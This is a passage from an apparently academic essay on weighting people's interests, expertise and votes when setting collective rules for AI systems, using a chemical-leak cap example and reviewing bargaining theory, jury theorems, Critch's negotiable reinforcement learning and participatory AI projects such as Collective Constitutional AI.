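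Each side in this example proposes the weights that suit it, and the larger group has more influence on the average. Heyd and Segal intend their model for moral disputes such as abortion, and think a two-stage vote makes no sense where people simply pursue their own satisfaction. They also warn that sorting people into categories can stigmatise them. Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal and asking citizens, before they vote, to weigh everyone's claims by how much the decision affects each claimant. This requires no official categories, but how well residents are protected then depends on whether customers are willing to judge impartially.

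A panel of officials or experts could estimate the stakes from evidence about injuries, costs and the alternatives people have. It would still have to decide how to treat strong feelings. Angell and Huseby count how important an interest is to the person who has it, while Brighouse and Fleurbaey deny that feeling strongly about an issue is enough to justify extra power. The stricter view seems better for the leak cap. Anxiety that keeps residents awake is a harm in its own right and can be evidence of other harms, but a customer's passionate opposition to regulation is a moral view and should be counted with the other moral views. Weak feelings do not prove that a stake is small, because people sometimes grow used to conditions that are bad for them.

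Some people, such as young children, cannot speak for themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give a child's share of power to whoever is most likely to represent the child's interests well. For most political issues, they think the whole electorate can share this role. Suppose ten children live among the 20 residents, and everyone has the original stakes. The Nash cap stays at 0.667 if all hundred adults share the children's weight equally, but falls to 0.571 if only the residents receive it. The residents are probably the better trustees here, because a leak would endanger both them and the children.

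### Rights and vetoes

Posner and Weyl regard legal rights, supermajority rules and weighted votes as crude protections for people with a lot at stake, and say these often lead to gridlock. But a right can protect people at risk of severe harm better than a weight can. In the earlier case of 8,000 customers and 20 residents, giving each resident an exponent of 10 lowers the Nash cap only from 0.995 to 0.952. Each resident would need an exponent of 300 to bring the cap down to 0.4, whereas a legal limit could set it there directly.

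Brighouse and Fleurbaey think rights follow from their principle, because rights protect people's control over matters in which only they have a stake, such as their own thoughts. But customers also have a stake in a leak cap, so proportionality alone would not give residents a veto. Angell and Huseby also want to protect individual rights from majority decisions, but do not rely on stake weights to do so. This seems sensible, because enough people with small stakes can always outvote someone with a large stake, even when votes are weighted in proportion to stakes.

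A veto gives stronger protection than a limit on risk, but it makes weights irrelevant. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) describes a rule under which a decision passes if the people who consent hold at least a set fraction of the total stake. Suppose each of 20 residents has a stake of 10 and each of 80 customers has a stake of 1. Residents then hold about 71% of the total, so with a threshold of two thirds they could approve a cap by themselves, while customers could not. With a threshold of 100%, which is Farzulla's own principle, everyone with a stake has the same veto, and a single customer with a stake of 1 could block a cap that would save lives.

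A limit on risk avoids that problem and lets the weights determine the cap below it, but it also changes the stakes. In the example with two equal-sized groups, once the law rules out caps above 0.4, the difference between the best and worst caps is 4 for residents and 0.63 for customers. The ratio of their stakes falls from 10 to about 6.3, and using the new ratio as the weight raises the Nash cap from 0.048 to 0.073. A stricter law would loosen the specification, even though it removed only caps that would not have been chosen anyway. The developer can prevent this by fixing the stake weights before imposing the legal limit.

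### Claims of enormous stakes

Suppose a resident bargaining with one customer claims to have a thousand times as much at stake as in the original example. If the developer believes this, the cap is 0.00000025 under the sum and 0.0005 under the stake-weighted Nash rule. The resident controls the outcome almost completely, much as an improbable moral theory with enormous stakes can control a decision made by maximising expected choiceworthiness.

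Doubting the claim doesn't necessarily help. If the developer gives the claim a 1% chance of being true and an ordinary stake of 1 a 99% chance, the resident's expected stake is still about 11. Using that as the resident's exponent gives a cap of 0.044. The resident could do better by claiming a million, unless the developer found the larger claim at least a thousand times less likely.

The developer can guard against inflated stakes more easily when a person claims them than when they belong to a moral theory. Moral theories may have no common scale, and a theory's stakes depend on its own account of value, so medical evidence couldn't show that they are inflated. People have similar bodies and can suffer similar injuries, which gives the developer evidence about how large their stakes could be. The developer could set a maximum stake based on death or the most severe injury a leak could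 cause, and require evidence from anyone who claims a higher stake than others in the same position.

Ignoring scale altogether would also stop the exaggeration, but it is a worse solution when the parties are people, because a theory isn't harmed when a bargaining rule disregards its enormous stakes. A resident with severe lung disease may really have far more to lose than a customer, but the unweighted Nash rule gives that resident no more protection than if a leak would cause only a mild cough.

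## Weighting by expertise

A toxicologist's estimate of how badly a leak would injure someone deserves more trust than a neighbour's guess. Among the ways of weighting stakeholders, expertise is the most like credence, because an expert's record indicates how likely the expert is to be right, just as a theory's credence does for the theory. People may therefore be tempted to give experts more influence over the whole decision, including the parts where no one's record is relevant.

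### The best weights for a factual question

Suppose five inspectors must decide whether a valve is faulty. One of them is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time. Before anyone looks, a fault is as likely as not. Missing a fault is as bad as reporting one that doesn't exist, and the inspectors make their mistakes independently. For panels like this, Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the most accurate rule. It gives each member a weight of

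log(p/(1 − p))

where p is that member's chance of being right, and it adopts the answer with the larger total weight.

The formula comes from multiplying odds. A fault report from the best inspector multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a report of a sound valve divides them by 9. For each of the other inspectors, the factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best inspector gets a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and each of the others gets ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

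The four weaker inspectors have a combined weight of 1.62, less than the best inspector's 2.20, so the panel should always follow the best inspector and will be right 90% of the time. With equal votes, it would be right only 78.6% of the time. If the best inspector is right, the majority is right when at least two of the other four are, which has a probability of 0.821. If the best inspector is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which has a probability of 0.475. The total is 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786.

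Less accurate judges can still improve a group's decisions if their votes are weighted well. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a panel with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the panel is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following either of the two best members alone. With the best weights, it is right 92.7% of the time, because the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

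A member's weight depends only on that member's own ability. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, because the panel should lean towards the opposite of what that person says. This is sensible for a witness but absurd for a stakeholder, because a resident's poor guesses about whether valves are faulty are no reason to move the leak cap away from what the resident wants.

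The formula requires an estimate of p. Shapley and Grofman suggest basing it on a track record of predictions or, where none exists, on the ratings that experts give each other. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the result to inputs other than votes, such as degrees of belief, so an inspector could report being 70% sure of a fault.

### When experts make the same mistakes

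If the four weaker inspectors read the same gauge and always agree, they control four of the five equal votes, and the panel is right only 60% of the time. Giving the best inspector more weight prevents this here, but individual weights don't always protect a panel from shared errors.

Suppose two engineers are each right 80% of the time and a third is right 85% of the time. Their weights are 1.39, 1.39 and 1.73, so any two who agree outvote the remaining one. If their errors are independent, the panel is right 91% of the time. If the first two rely on the same sensor data and always make the same mistakes, they still outvote the third, and accuracy falls to 80%. Shapley and Grofman recommend grouping people whose errors go together and treating each group as one judge. The pair would then share one weight of 1.39, the third engineer would outvote them, and the panel would be right 85% of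 the time.

Dependence between judges can also make a majority vote more accurate. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three judges is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, independently, a judge picked at random is right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent judges of the same average ability. When all three agree, they must be wrong, so reversing unanimous votes and otherwise going with the majority raises the accuracy slightly, to 82%.

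Adding more experts does not fix bad evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, even a very large group can only be as reliable as the evidence its members share. If the plant's maintenance records are misleading in a tenth of cases and helpful in the rest, the accuracy of a panel reading them approaches 90%, not 100%, as the panel grows. A developer in this position should pay for a second source of evidence before hiring more people to read the first.

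### Facts in the world model, values in the bargain

Nitzan and Paroush's theorem is about people with identical objectives and different abilities, such as the department heads who manage a firm together. Residents and customers have different objectives, so the theorem gives no weights for a bargain between them. Suppose the customers' representative is right about valves 90% of the time and the residents' representative 60%, and a developer uses their log-odds weights as exponents in the Nash rule anyway. The leak cap then rises from 0.333 to 0.730, although the residents have as much to lose as before.

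The customers' representative should instead influence the world model. If a metallurgist shows that the valves corrode faster than the designers assumed, the world model should predict more leaks, and the verifier may reject a controller that it would have certified before. The finding may also change the parties' utilities, because customers must now give up more production to meet a given cap, but it is no reason to change anyone's exponent.

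*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives this separation a formal basis. It sets aside what Mongin (2016) calls "spurious unanimity", in which people agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, as Jasper and Kamal did about the film.

Gilboa and his co-authors require society to respect unanimous indifference only between options for which everyone agrees on the probabilities. It follows that society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities, and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities, but the two sets of weights can differ. An analyst could give a toxicologist most of the weight on the probability of injury and still give every person the same weight on utility. The theorem doesn't determine either set of weights.

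Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people agree only because each has different private information. Suppose an alarm works if and only if two of its parts come from the same batch. One engineer knows which of two batches the first part came from, another knows this about the second part, and each puts the chance that the alarm works at 50%. If they shared their information, they would know whether it works. Experts should therefore share their evidence before anyone averages their probabilities.

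Experts may also give ranges of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a reform worth 30 in one state of the world and −70 in another, compared with 0 for the status quo. The reform is at least as good as the status quo only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither can conclude that it is high enough. An earlier rule would let society adopt 0.8 as its only estimate and approve the reform anyway.

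Kurata and Nakamura's rule prevents this. For every pairing of one of Ann's probabilities with one of Bob's, society must keep at least one weighted average of the two. Given 0.6 and 0.3, society must therefore keep an estimate no higher than 0.6, and the reform is not worthwhile at any such estimate. Likewise, a developer could not build the plant's world model on the single most convenient figure in the experts' ranges.

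### Thresholds that mix facts and values

The separation becomes harder when an expert's answer includes a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose a toxicologist finds no injury in animals exposed to less than 50 units of the chemical, divides by 100 and recommends 0.5 units as the safe limit for people. Part of that factor of 100 may reflect evidence that some people are more sensitive than the animals. The rest is a decision about how sensitive a person the limit should protect, which toxicology can't settle. The developer should ask the toxicologist what share of people each exposure would injure and leave the choice of limit to the bargain.

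The world model can also contain a value judgement that is easy to miss. Suppose experts' central estimate of a controller's yearly leak probability is 1 in 5,000, but they see a 5% chance that the true probability is above 1 in 1,000. The controller meets a cap of 1 in 2,000 if the developer uses the central estimate, but fails if the developer requires 95% confidence that the leak probability is below the cap. Changing the required confidence can affect residents as much as changing the cap, even though it looks like a technical setting. The parties should therefore bargain over the cap and the confidence level together.

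The five inspectors also face a mixed threshold when the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Suppose missing a fault is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary repair. The panel should then order a repair whenever the odds of a fault are better than 1 to 10. If the best inspector reports a sound valve and the other four split evenly, the odds are 1 to 9, so the panel should order the repair even though the valve is probably fine. The inspectors' log-odds weights stay the same, but someone has to set the factor of ten by deciding how bad a leak is compared with lost production.

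Some expertise is about how good or bad an outcome is for a person. A nurse who has treated chemical burns may know better than an uninjured resident what living with one is like. The developer should use the nurse's knowledge as evidence about the residents' utilities, but it doesn't give the nurse a separate share in the bargain.

People who think that moral questions have correct answers pose a harder challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a parliament's decision on health funding, for instance, may depend on moral facts as well as empirical ones. If so, some people may be better than others at judging how much risk it is right to impose, and the case for giving their views more weight would resemble the case for trusting the best inspector.

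### Extra votes for the wise

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that everyone should have at least one vote and that people better at making wise and just decisions should have two or more. Estlund shows in *One Person, at Least One Vote?* that John Rawls, usually a critic of Mill's utilitarianism, accepted the form of this argument. Rawls wrote that "plural voting may be perfectly just" if the people with fewer votes would accept the inequality in return for better protection of their other liberties.

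Estlund reads Rawls as treating equal votes mainly as a means of protecting more important liberties, so equality was only a presumption. Residents could accept a larger weight for engineers on the same ground, if this made the residents safer. But neither Mill nor Rawls would have given extra votes to the rich. Mill thought property was a poor measure of competence, and extra votes would add to the power that wealth already brings.

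Under the log-odds formula, a double vote is about right for someone who judges correctly 70% of the time if ordinary citizens do so 60% of the time, since the weights are 0.85 and 0.41. This holds only if their errors are independent. Suppose ten graduates share a bias that makes them all vote the same way, right 70% of the time, while fifteen other citizens judge independently, each right 60% of the time. With double votes, the graduates outvote the others 20 to 15, so the group is right 70% of the time, whereas a majority of the fifteen alone would be right about 79% of the time.

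| Who votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| The fifteen other citizens alone | 79% |
| Everyone, one vote each | 71% |
| Everyone, two votes for each graduate | 70% |
| Everyone, two votes for the ten graduates together | 82% |

Each graduate is a better judge, but giving each of them a second vote makes the group slightly worse. They improve the decision only if the rule counts them as one judge. People with the same education or profession often learn from the same sources, so this problem is likely to arise wherever extra weight depends on a credential.

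Identifying the wise is an even bigger problem. Engineers can check an inspector's record against valves they later take apart, but no similar record exists for judgements about acceptable risk. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no correct answer exists, "correct" could mean what a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. Expertise would then mean agreement with that majority. If customers greatly outnumbered residents, customers would count as wiser about the cap for that reason alone.

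According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Estlund grants that some people are more competent than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. People who lose influence are owed a justification, and "we know better" is inadequate if they can reasonably dispute who "we" are. In the notes to an earlier article, Estlund points out that people once used similar arguments about competence to deny the vote to women, black people and people without property.

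*Political Quality* (Estlund 2000) nevertheless defends unequal influence. Estlund argues that a society should accept some inequality in political input, such as spending on public debate, if this increases total input and so improves decisions. In one illustration, citizens buy vouchers for political spending at rising prices, from $50 for one to about $1,028 for five. The sales raise total spending from $1 million to about $5.1 million. Estlund assumes that each extra unit of input closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a society's current reliability and infallibility, so each unit helps, but less than the one before.

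This scheme avoids the main objection to Mill's because nobody has to decide who is wise. But the richest citizens would probably buy the most vouchers, and the argument works only if extra spending informs people more than it distorts the debate. A developer can get much of the benefit at less risk by giving some people more time to present evidence, or by paying for residents to hire their own toxicologist. Both options bring more information to the bargain without changing anyone's exponent.

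### Letting participants decide which values are wiser

Another way to avoid naming experts in advance is to let participants judge one another's values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask an AI system, including one about abortion advice.

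A chatbot interviewed participants about what an answer should take into account and turned their replies into "values cards". One value was to help the person asking find people with more life experience who could offer perspective. Participants then saw pairs of values and judged which was wiser for the question at hand. Each judgement linked the less wise value to the wiser one, and the links formed a "moral graph", in which the values that participants considered wisest ranked highest.

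Klingefjord and colleagues report that the process often favoured "expert" values. They used relevant experience as a proxy for expertise, so in the abortion case they looked at values from women who had sought advice about an abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others had not judged their value the wisest.

This is encouraging evidence that people will sometimes defer to those with more experience without being told to. It is weaker evidence that the winning values were wiser. People who have faced a decision know things that others don't, but they often disagree with each other about it. The fairness figure measures satisfaction, and participants had little at stake in how a chatbot answered three questions. They might be less generous if the result determined the risk to their own homes.

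The method also weights values, unlike a bargain, which weights people with conflicting interests. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their approach is not the best for situations that are fundamentally about power, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The leak cap is close to such a case. A moral graph could still help the parties choose principles for the bargain, such as special protection for severe injuries, before they settle on a number.

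### Rewarding good predictions with influence

All these proposals need someone to judge who is competent. In a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, events determine this instead. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) considers two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them but have different beliefs about the world. He asks which policies are efficient when each party judges by its own beliefs.

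Critch proves that at every step, such a policy must maximise

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the parties assigned to what the machine has observed so far, and E₁ and E₂ are the parties' expected utilities, each based on that party's own beliefs. If both weights start at 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the products are 0.4 and 0.2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

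Critch illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot dividing the cake will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. An equal split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. Fixed weights can't produce this policy, because they would favour the same person whatever the colour.

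To prove the theorem, Critch imagines that a hidden coin toss, weighted by w₁ and w₂, determines both whose beliefs are true and whose utilities count. A machine that serves both parties efficiently behaves as if it were inferring how the coin landed, so each observation shifts its weights exactly as evidence would shift credences. Critch accepts that the coin is a fiction and that it mixes questions of fact with questions of value. The fact that Alice is right about the colour is not evidence that her appetite matters more than Bob's.

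The effect on the leak cap can be large. Suppose residents and customers agree today on how to set the cap after next year's inspection. Residents think there is an 80% chance that the inspectors will find corrosion, and customers think the chance is 40%. Whatever the inspectors find, a cap of x gives residents a utility of 1 − x and customers a utility of √x. The two groups start with equal weights in a weighted sum of these utilities.

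| Inspection result | Residents' probability | Customers' probability | New weights, residents and customers | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.06 |
| No corrosion | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 |

With fixed equal weights, the cap would be 0.25 in both cases, which would give residents 0.75 and customers 0.5. Under the shifting weights, residents still expect 0.75, but customers expect 0.7. If residents started with a weight of 0.52 instead of 0.5, both groups would expect to gain.

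### Would the parties accept it?

They might before the inspection. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If customers have seen maintenance records that residents haven't, residents should revise their beliefs before betting against them. Critch suggests that a party might trade some of its weight for such information. He also lists problems the theorem leaves open, including how to choose the starting weights, ensure that each party does at least as well as it would without a deal, and stop parties from misreporting their beliefs and fallback options.

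The agreement is harder to sustain once the result is known. If the inspectors find no corrosion, the cap goes to the legal maximum and residents gain nothing over manual control, so they have good reason to withdraw. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) restate the theorem and recognise that such contracts help only if the parties will still uphold them after the implicit bets are settled.

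Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) simulated this problem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. An agent moved around a grid on behalf of two parties. One party wanted it to reach the first of two goals and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed each move had a 20% chance of failing.

When moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second goal but turned towards the first after eight successes in a row. By then the second party's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value, and that party's expected reward dropped sharply. When moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and it could expect no further reward. Desai and colleagues warn that losing parties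 may be tempted to stop cooperating.

The agreement also faces a moral objection, even if everyone keeps to it. Under the test that Gilboa and colleagues propose in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, the shifting cap would not count as a real improvement, because no single belief would make it attractive to both groups. With equal starting weights, residents lose from the cap unless the chance of corrosion is at least 80%, and customers lose unless the chance is at most 67%. The test does allow many deals between people who disagree. In one of the paper's examples, an inventor thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success and an investor thinks the chance is 30%, but the investment makes sense for both on either estimate because it moves risk to someone more willing to bear it.

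Defenders of Critch's rule can reply that adults may bet on their own beliefs. This is fair when Alice and Bob are betting a cake, but residents would be betting their protection from a leak, and their children would bear the result without having agreed to it. A mistaken forecast about corrosion is a reason to trust someone's next forecast less, but not a reason to treat an injury to that person as less important.

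Parties who share a world model avoid the problem. If they all give the same probability to each observation, P₁ equals P₂, the weights never change, and Critch's rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. The developer can therefore use forecasting records to settle the world model first, then have the parties bargain over the cap using weights that don't depend on those records. Some parties will then be unable to make a bet they wanted, and a few may refuse to cooperate without it. Critch was mainly concerned with two nations that might race to build rival AI systems if they didn't cooperate, and a bet that keeps both in the agreement could be worth its unfairness in that case. The stakes are lower for residents and customers, who only go back to manual control if they fail to agree.

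## How AI projects have set weights, and who chose them

WeBuildAI, a project published in 2019, let the people affected by an algorithm vote on how much weight each group of them should get. The algorithm served a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from donors to organisations that help people in need. Someone must choose which organisation receives each donation, and the choice may favour short trips or the neediest recipients. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's employees built computer models of their views, and the models then voted on their behalf.

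*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that each model ranked the options and the Borda rule combined the rankings, giving an option more points the higher it came in each one. A separate vote on weights gave employees 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

These shares can differ a lot from influence. Suppose there are only two options and the models within each group agree. The option employees favour then wins unless all three other groups oppose it. On Kolodny's measure of influence, the chance of being decisive, employees score 3/4 and each other group scores 1/4. Donors therefore have as much influence as recipient organisations, even though recipient organisations have more than twice the weight of donors.

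It is also unclear what such shares measure. If participants favoured employees because employees know how the whole service runs, they were weighting by expertise. But the models also included value judgments, such as how far a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood, and knowing the service well doesn't settle those.

### Counting votes on principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a chatbot. The participants in this project, Collective Constitutional AI, resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, an online tool that lets people agree, disagree or pass on each statement. The team turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training the model.

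Everyone could vote on the same terms, but people did not have equal influence on the result. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the project measured consensus by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher.

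This product has the same form as a Nash rule with an exponent of 1 for each group. When both groups agree at the same rate, one more supporter in the smaller group raises the score about four times as much as one more in the larger group. This weighting stops a majority from writing all the principles, but it does not give persons equal weight. The team chose the measure, removed unsuitable statements and reworded the rest, so the public did not control the whole process. The resulting model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less social bias.

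Later work has varied what participants contribute and how researchers describe whose views count. The moral graph asked participants to judge which values are wiser instead of voting on statements. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* presents AI systems built from parts that different people supply, and suggests that contributors' votes could count in proportion to their contributions. The researchers still assembled and ran the systems themselves. Weighting by contribution would give no vote to someone who lives beside an industrial plant but has no data or model to offer.

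Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate the question of whose preferences count from how a model should handle disagreement. Only 29 of the 70 works they reviewed met their requirement to specify both a goal and a group of real people whose judgements define success. When they combine groups into a population, they weight each group by its share of that population, so each person counts equally.

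They also show that a model can match overall opinion while badly misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an answer. A model that swaps the two figures misrepresents both groups but still matches the overall figure of 50%. Correct weights therefore don't ensure that a model represents any group accurately.

### Equal averages for heart transplants

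In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Each question showed two possible sets of results for the whole system, and participants chose one or said the two were too close to call. After about 40 questions on average, an algorithm estimated how much weight each person gave to each of six goals. The researchers scaled each person's weights to sum to 1, then averaged them across the 26 people who finished.

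| Goal | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shorter travel distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The scaling keeps each person's priorities but discards how much the person cares overall. Multiplying all of someone's weights by ten would not change any of their answers, so the comparisons cannot measure this intensity. A patient waiting for a heart would have the same total influence as a professor with no connection to transplants. This suits someone who wants equal weight for persons, but not someone who thinks influence should grow with a person's stake in the outcome. It also stops participants from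 gaining influence by exaggerating how much they care overall.

There is also more than one way to equalize people's weights. The table uses weights that sum to 1, but the paper's appendix defines the average for weights whose squares sum to 1. The two methods express the same preferences for a single person but can give different results for a group. Suppose one person cares only about years of life gained and another cares equally about that and survival on the waiting list. The table's method gives years of life 75% of the combined weight. The appendix's method gives it 71%, because the second person's weights become 0.71 each and total 1.41, while the first person's total stays at 1. With six goals, the appendix's method would give someone who valued them all equally about 2.4 times the total weight of someone who valued only one.

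The choice of participants also affects who counts. The researchers recruited from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 respondents had doctorates. Another 22 people left before finishing, after about eight questions on average, and the researchers gave them no weight. Zilberstein and colleagues observe that 26 is comparable to the number of large transplant centres in the United States, but a similar number doesn't make the respondents representative of those centres, let alone of the patients.

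How much this matters depends on the decision. In a simulation using records from 2019, a policy optimised for the average weights gained 10.1 years of life per heart, compared with 4.5 under the current US policy. It did better on five of the six goals and worse on travel distance. If the other weights kept their proportions, distance would need more than half of the total weight on the study's scales for the current policy to come out ahead. Even a small and unusual sample is therefore informative about that comparison.

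The weights matter more in a comparison with a policy that always chooses the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. That policy gains slightly more years of life per heart (10.2), but gives transplants to only 61% of patients from poor communities, compared with 66% under the optimised policy. Someone who cared only about years of life would prefer it, but it does worse under the study's average weights. A health agency would need a much better sample of the people affected to choose between the two policies.

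### What a softmax does to scores

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose giving some groups more weight for their expertise and for how severely AI affects them. Their framework scores how much an AI system threatens democracy. Seven groups propose how much each kind of risk should count: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. Group k gets a combined score of

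uₖ = log pₖ + βₖ × expertiseₖ + γₖ × impactₖ

where pₖ is a probability that measures how well the risk model fits that group's view. The factor βₖ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and γₖ is between 0.8 and 2, with the highest values for affected communities. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

wₖ = exp(uₖ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(u₇))

The ratio of two groups' weights is exp(u₁ − u₂), so one extra point of combined score multiplies a group's weight relative to another's by e, or about 2.7. A group that leads six tied groups by one point gets 31% of the total weight. A lead of two points gives it 55%, and a lead of five gives it 96%. Because of the factors β and γ, one extra point for expertise multiplies a group's relative weight by 1.6 to 4.5, and one extra point for impact multiplies it by 2.2 to 7.4.

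In the risk-cap example, equal scores would put the Nash cap at 0.333. One extra point for customers would raise it to 0.576, while one extra point for residents would lower it to 0.155. Sahoo and Chhawacharia do not specify a scale for expertise or impact. An official who graded groups from 0 to 10 could therefore give one group nearly all the weight, while the same judgements on a scale from 0 to 1 would produce much more even weights.

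The exponential is well justified for the first term, because the exponential of a log probability is the probability itself. With that term alone, each group's weight would be proportional to how well the model fits that group, much as Critch's weights follow the parties' predictions. But the formula also treats a point of expertise or impact as if it were the same kind of evidence, which would make sense only if someone had defined a point as the amount that should multiply a group's influence by 2.7.

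For impact, the softmax rule conflicts with weighting groups in proportion to their stake. If an impact score measured stake directly, moving from 1 to 2 should double a group's weight, while moving from 9 to 10 should raise it by only 11%. The softmax multiplies the weight by the same factor in both cases. Dividing each group's score by the total would preserve those proportions, and the weights would still sum to 1 as long as no score was negative.

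The weights also depend on how people are grouped. Technical experts and academic researchers count as separate groups, although many people belong to both. If all seven groups had the same score, these two would together have twice the weight of affected communities. The softmax lacks clone independence, so a group could gain weight by splitting.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia argue that every risk score involves political choices and that an explicit formula lets people dispute them. This is an advantage over private judgement, but people can dispute the factor of 2.7 only if someone tells them about it. If groups still disagree strongly after deliberation, the proposal adopts the most protective assessment from directly affected communities, so the weights no longer affect the result. The formula is still a proposal, and they leave testing it on past failures of AI governance to future work.

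### Weights that models apply unasked

A developer can also adopt weights without anyone choosing them, by asking a language model for a recommendation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested this with eight business decisions, including how to cut costs, where to move a facility and how to respond to a crisis. Each prompt listed one request each from shareholders, employees, customers, communities and "sustainability". In the cost-cutting case, shareholders wanted aggressive cuts to improve margins and employees wanted to avoid layoffs. The model had to rank the five stakeholders by priority for that decision, without being told how much any of them should count.

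Park used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each version gave 50 valid rankings per decision, or 400 in total. Park gave five points to the stakeholder in first place, four to the second and so on down to one, then divided by 15 so that the weights in each ranking summed to 1.

| | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
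|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |

Before assistant training, shareholders had an average weight of 0.279, compared with 0.200 if all five stakeholders counted equally. The gap looks modest partly because the points system would give even a stakeholder who always came first only 0.333. After the training, shareholders' average rank corresponds to a weight of about 0.199 and customers' to about 0.275. The total distance from equal weights fell only from 0.316 to 0.300, so the training mostly moved the extra weight from shareholders to customers.

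The 69% figure therefore describes a raw model, which few organisations would use for advice. Park did not give the ranking task to GPT or Claude, so the study doesn't show how those systems rank stakeholders. Rankings also don't measure how strong a priority is, because a stakeholder gets the same points for coming first narrowly or by a wide margin. The 0.200 benchmark may not be right either, because moving a factory may matter far more to a town than to customers, and the five categories contain different numbers of people.

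In a separate experiment, Park asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose between two options in each of 20 business cases. Both models initially favoured the option that put values such as safety or honesty first. Park then added pressure towards the other option, such as by saying the company was close to bankruptcy. GPT switched its majority choice in 15 of 60 combinations of case and pressure, and Claude in 1 of 60. So a developer can't assume that a sentence in the prompt will replace a model's priorities, although newer models may respond differently. It is safer to set stakeholder weights outside the model and use the model only for tasks such as summarising evidence.

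### Who weighs the votes on weights?

Researchers made important weighting choices in all these projects, even when participants voted. A developer could try to let participants make more of these choices. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a public budget, lets participants vote online on how much of the money individual votes should control. The rest goes to "impact fields", which participants discuss in groups, and the same vote decides how much each field counts.

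But someone must also decide how to count that vote. Suppose residents think they deserve extra weight because a leak would endanger them, and they lose a vote on the question in which everyone's vote counts equally. They can object that the vote assumed the equality they were disputing. A second vote on how to count the first would be open to the same objection, as would any later vote.

Heyd and Segal accept that voting cannot settle all of its own rules. They would stop after one round of proposals and give each group the average of the weights that members propose for it. They prove that, with more than three groups, two conditions lead to this rule:

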